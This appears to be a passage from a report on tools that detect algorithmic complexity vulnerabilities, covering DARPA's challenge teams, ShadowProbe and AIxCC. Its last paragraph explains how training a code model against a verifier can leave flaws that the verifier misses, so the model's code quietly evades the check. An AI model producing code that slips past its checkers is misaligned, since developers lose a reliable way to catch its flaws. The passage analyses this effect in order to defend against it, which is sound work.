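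Holland, Santhanam and colleagues state in *Statically-informed Dynamic Analysis Tools to Detect Algorithmic Complexity Vulnerabilities* that a fully automated detector is impossible. In their approach, a person uses static analysis to find loops that may use too much time or memory, then runs the program to test them. The impossibility proof for growth rates rules out a tool that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that a person has to choose the loops.

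The control team worked even more manually. Its analysts translated compiled programs back into source code and read them, measured where the time went, and used a debugger to force a program into a resource-intensive state before they knew which input would lead there. With profilers and debuggers, they could see only what happened on inputs they already had. They automated the check for familiar weaknesses with ACSploit, a tool that generates known worst-case inputs for common algorithms. It can confirm that a program has a known weakness but can't discover a new one. A verifier could reuse a collection of such inputs with little computation, since this involves no search.

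At the end of 2018, the control team also reviewed tools from eight research groups. The tools were prototypes, and the team had considerable difficulty building and running many of them. A tool that works only with its inventors' help is of little use as a verifier, even if they score well with it.

### From Java programs to model-written code

Newer tools automate much of what these teams did by hand. In ShadowProbe, for example, a language model writes the input generators. Xie and colleagues needed 391 to 1,735 lines of new code to support each programming language. They ran ShadowProbe automatically on ten Java test programs, while Badger required a lot of manual work on the same set.

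ShadowProbe's recall of 71% can't be compared directly with the control team's results. ShadowProbe examined single functions and had their source code. The control team worked from compiled applications and had to decide whether an attacker could do enough damage within the budget. A slow function can be harmless in its program, as Apache's quadratic method was, so DARPA's question was harder but closer to what the operator of a service needs to know.

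DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, removed human analysts from the search. Teams built autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair security flaws in C and Java software. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that in the final these systems together found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. They analysed 54 million lines of code for about $359,000. The 77% covers security flaws in general, so it is not a detection rate for complexity flaws, but the result weakens the argument that a person has to guide the search.

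Some of the earlier findings were specific to the version of Java in use at the time. When CyberPoint moved from Java 7 to Java 8, one of its planted flaws disappeared because the new version did the relevant arithmetic faster. Java also optimises code while it runs, so a server that has just started can be slower than one that has already handled a thousand requests. Raytheon BBN notes that real programs are much larger than the challenge programs and use many more libraries, which would have made the Utah team's problem worse.

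The flaws in model-written code probably resemble accidental flaws more than planted ones, because models learn from code that people wrote for ordinary purposes. Raytheon BBN often based the complexity flaws it planted on research into well-known algorithms. The confirmed polynomial-time flaws that ShadowProbe found came mostly from common coding habits, such as copying the rest of a string on each pass through a loop or repeatedly removing the first item of a list. Many were in code that processes text, which language models often write.

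Training a model against a verifier can make its accidental flaws behave more like planted ones. Suppose 10% of the model's programs have a flaw that the verifier catches and another 10% have one that it misses, so the verifier's recall is 50%. Training penalizes only the first kind. If that kind falls to 1% and the other stays at 10%, recall drops to 9%, even though the verifier hasn't changed and nobody has tried to fool it. The remaining flaws are mostly ones the verifier can't detect, as if someone had chosen them to evade it. Recall measured on human-written code would then greatly overstate the verifier's recall on the model's code, and the developer would need a different checker, not used in training, to discover this.
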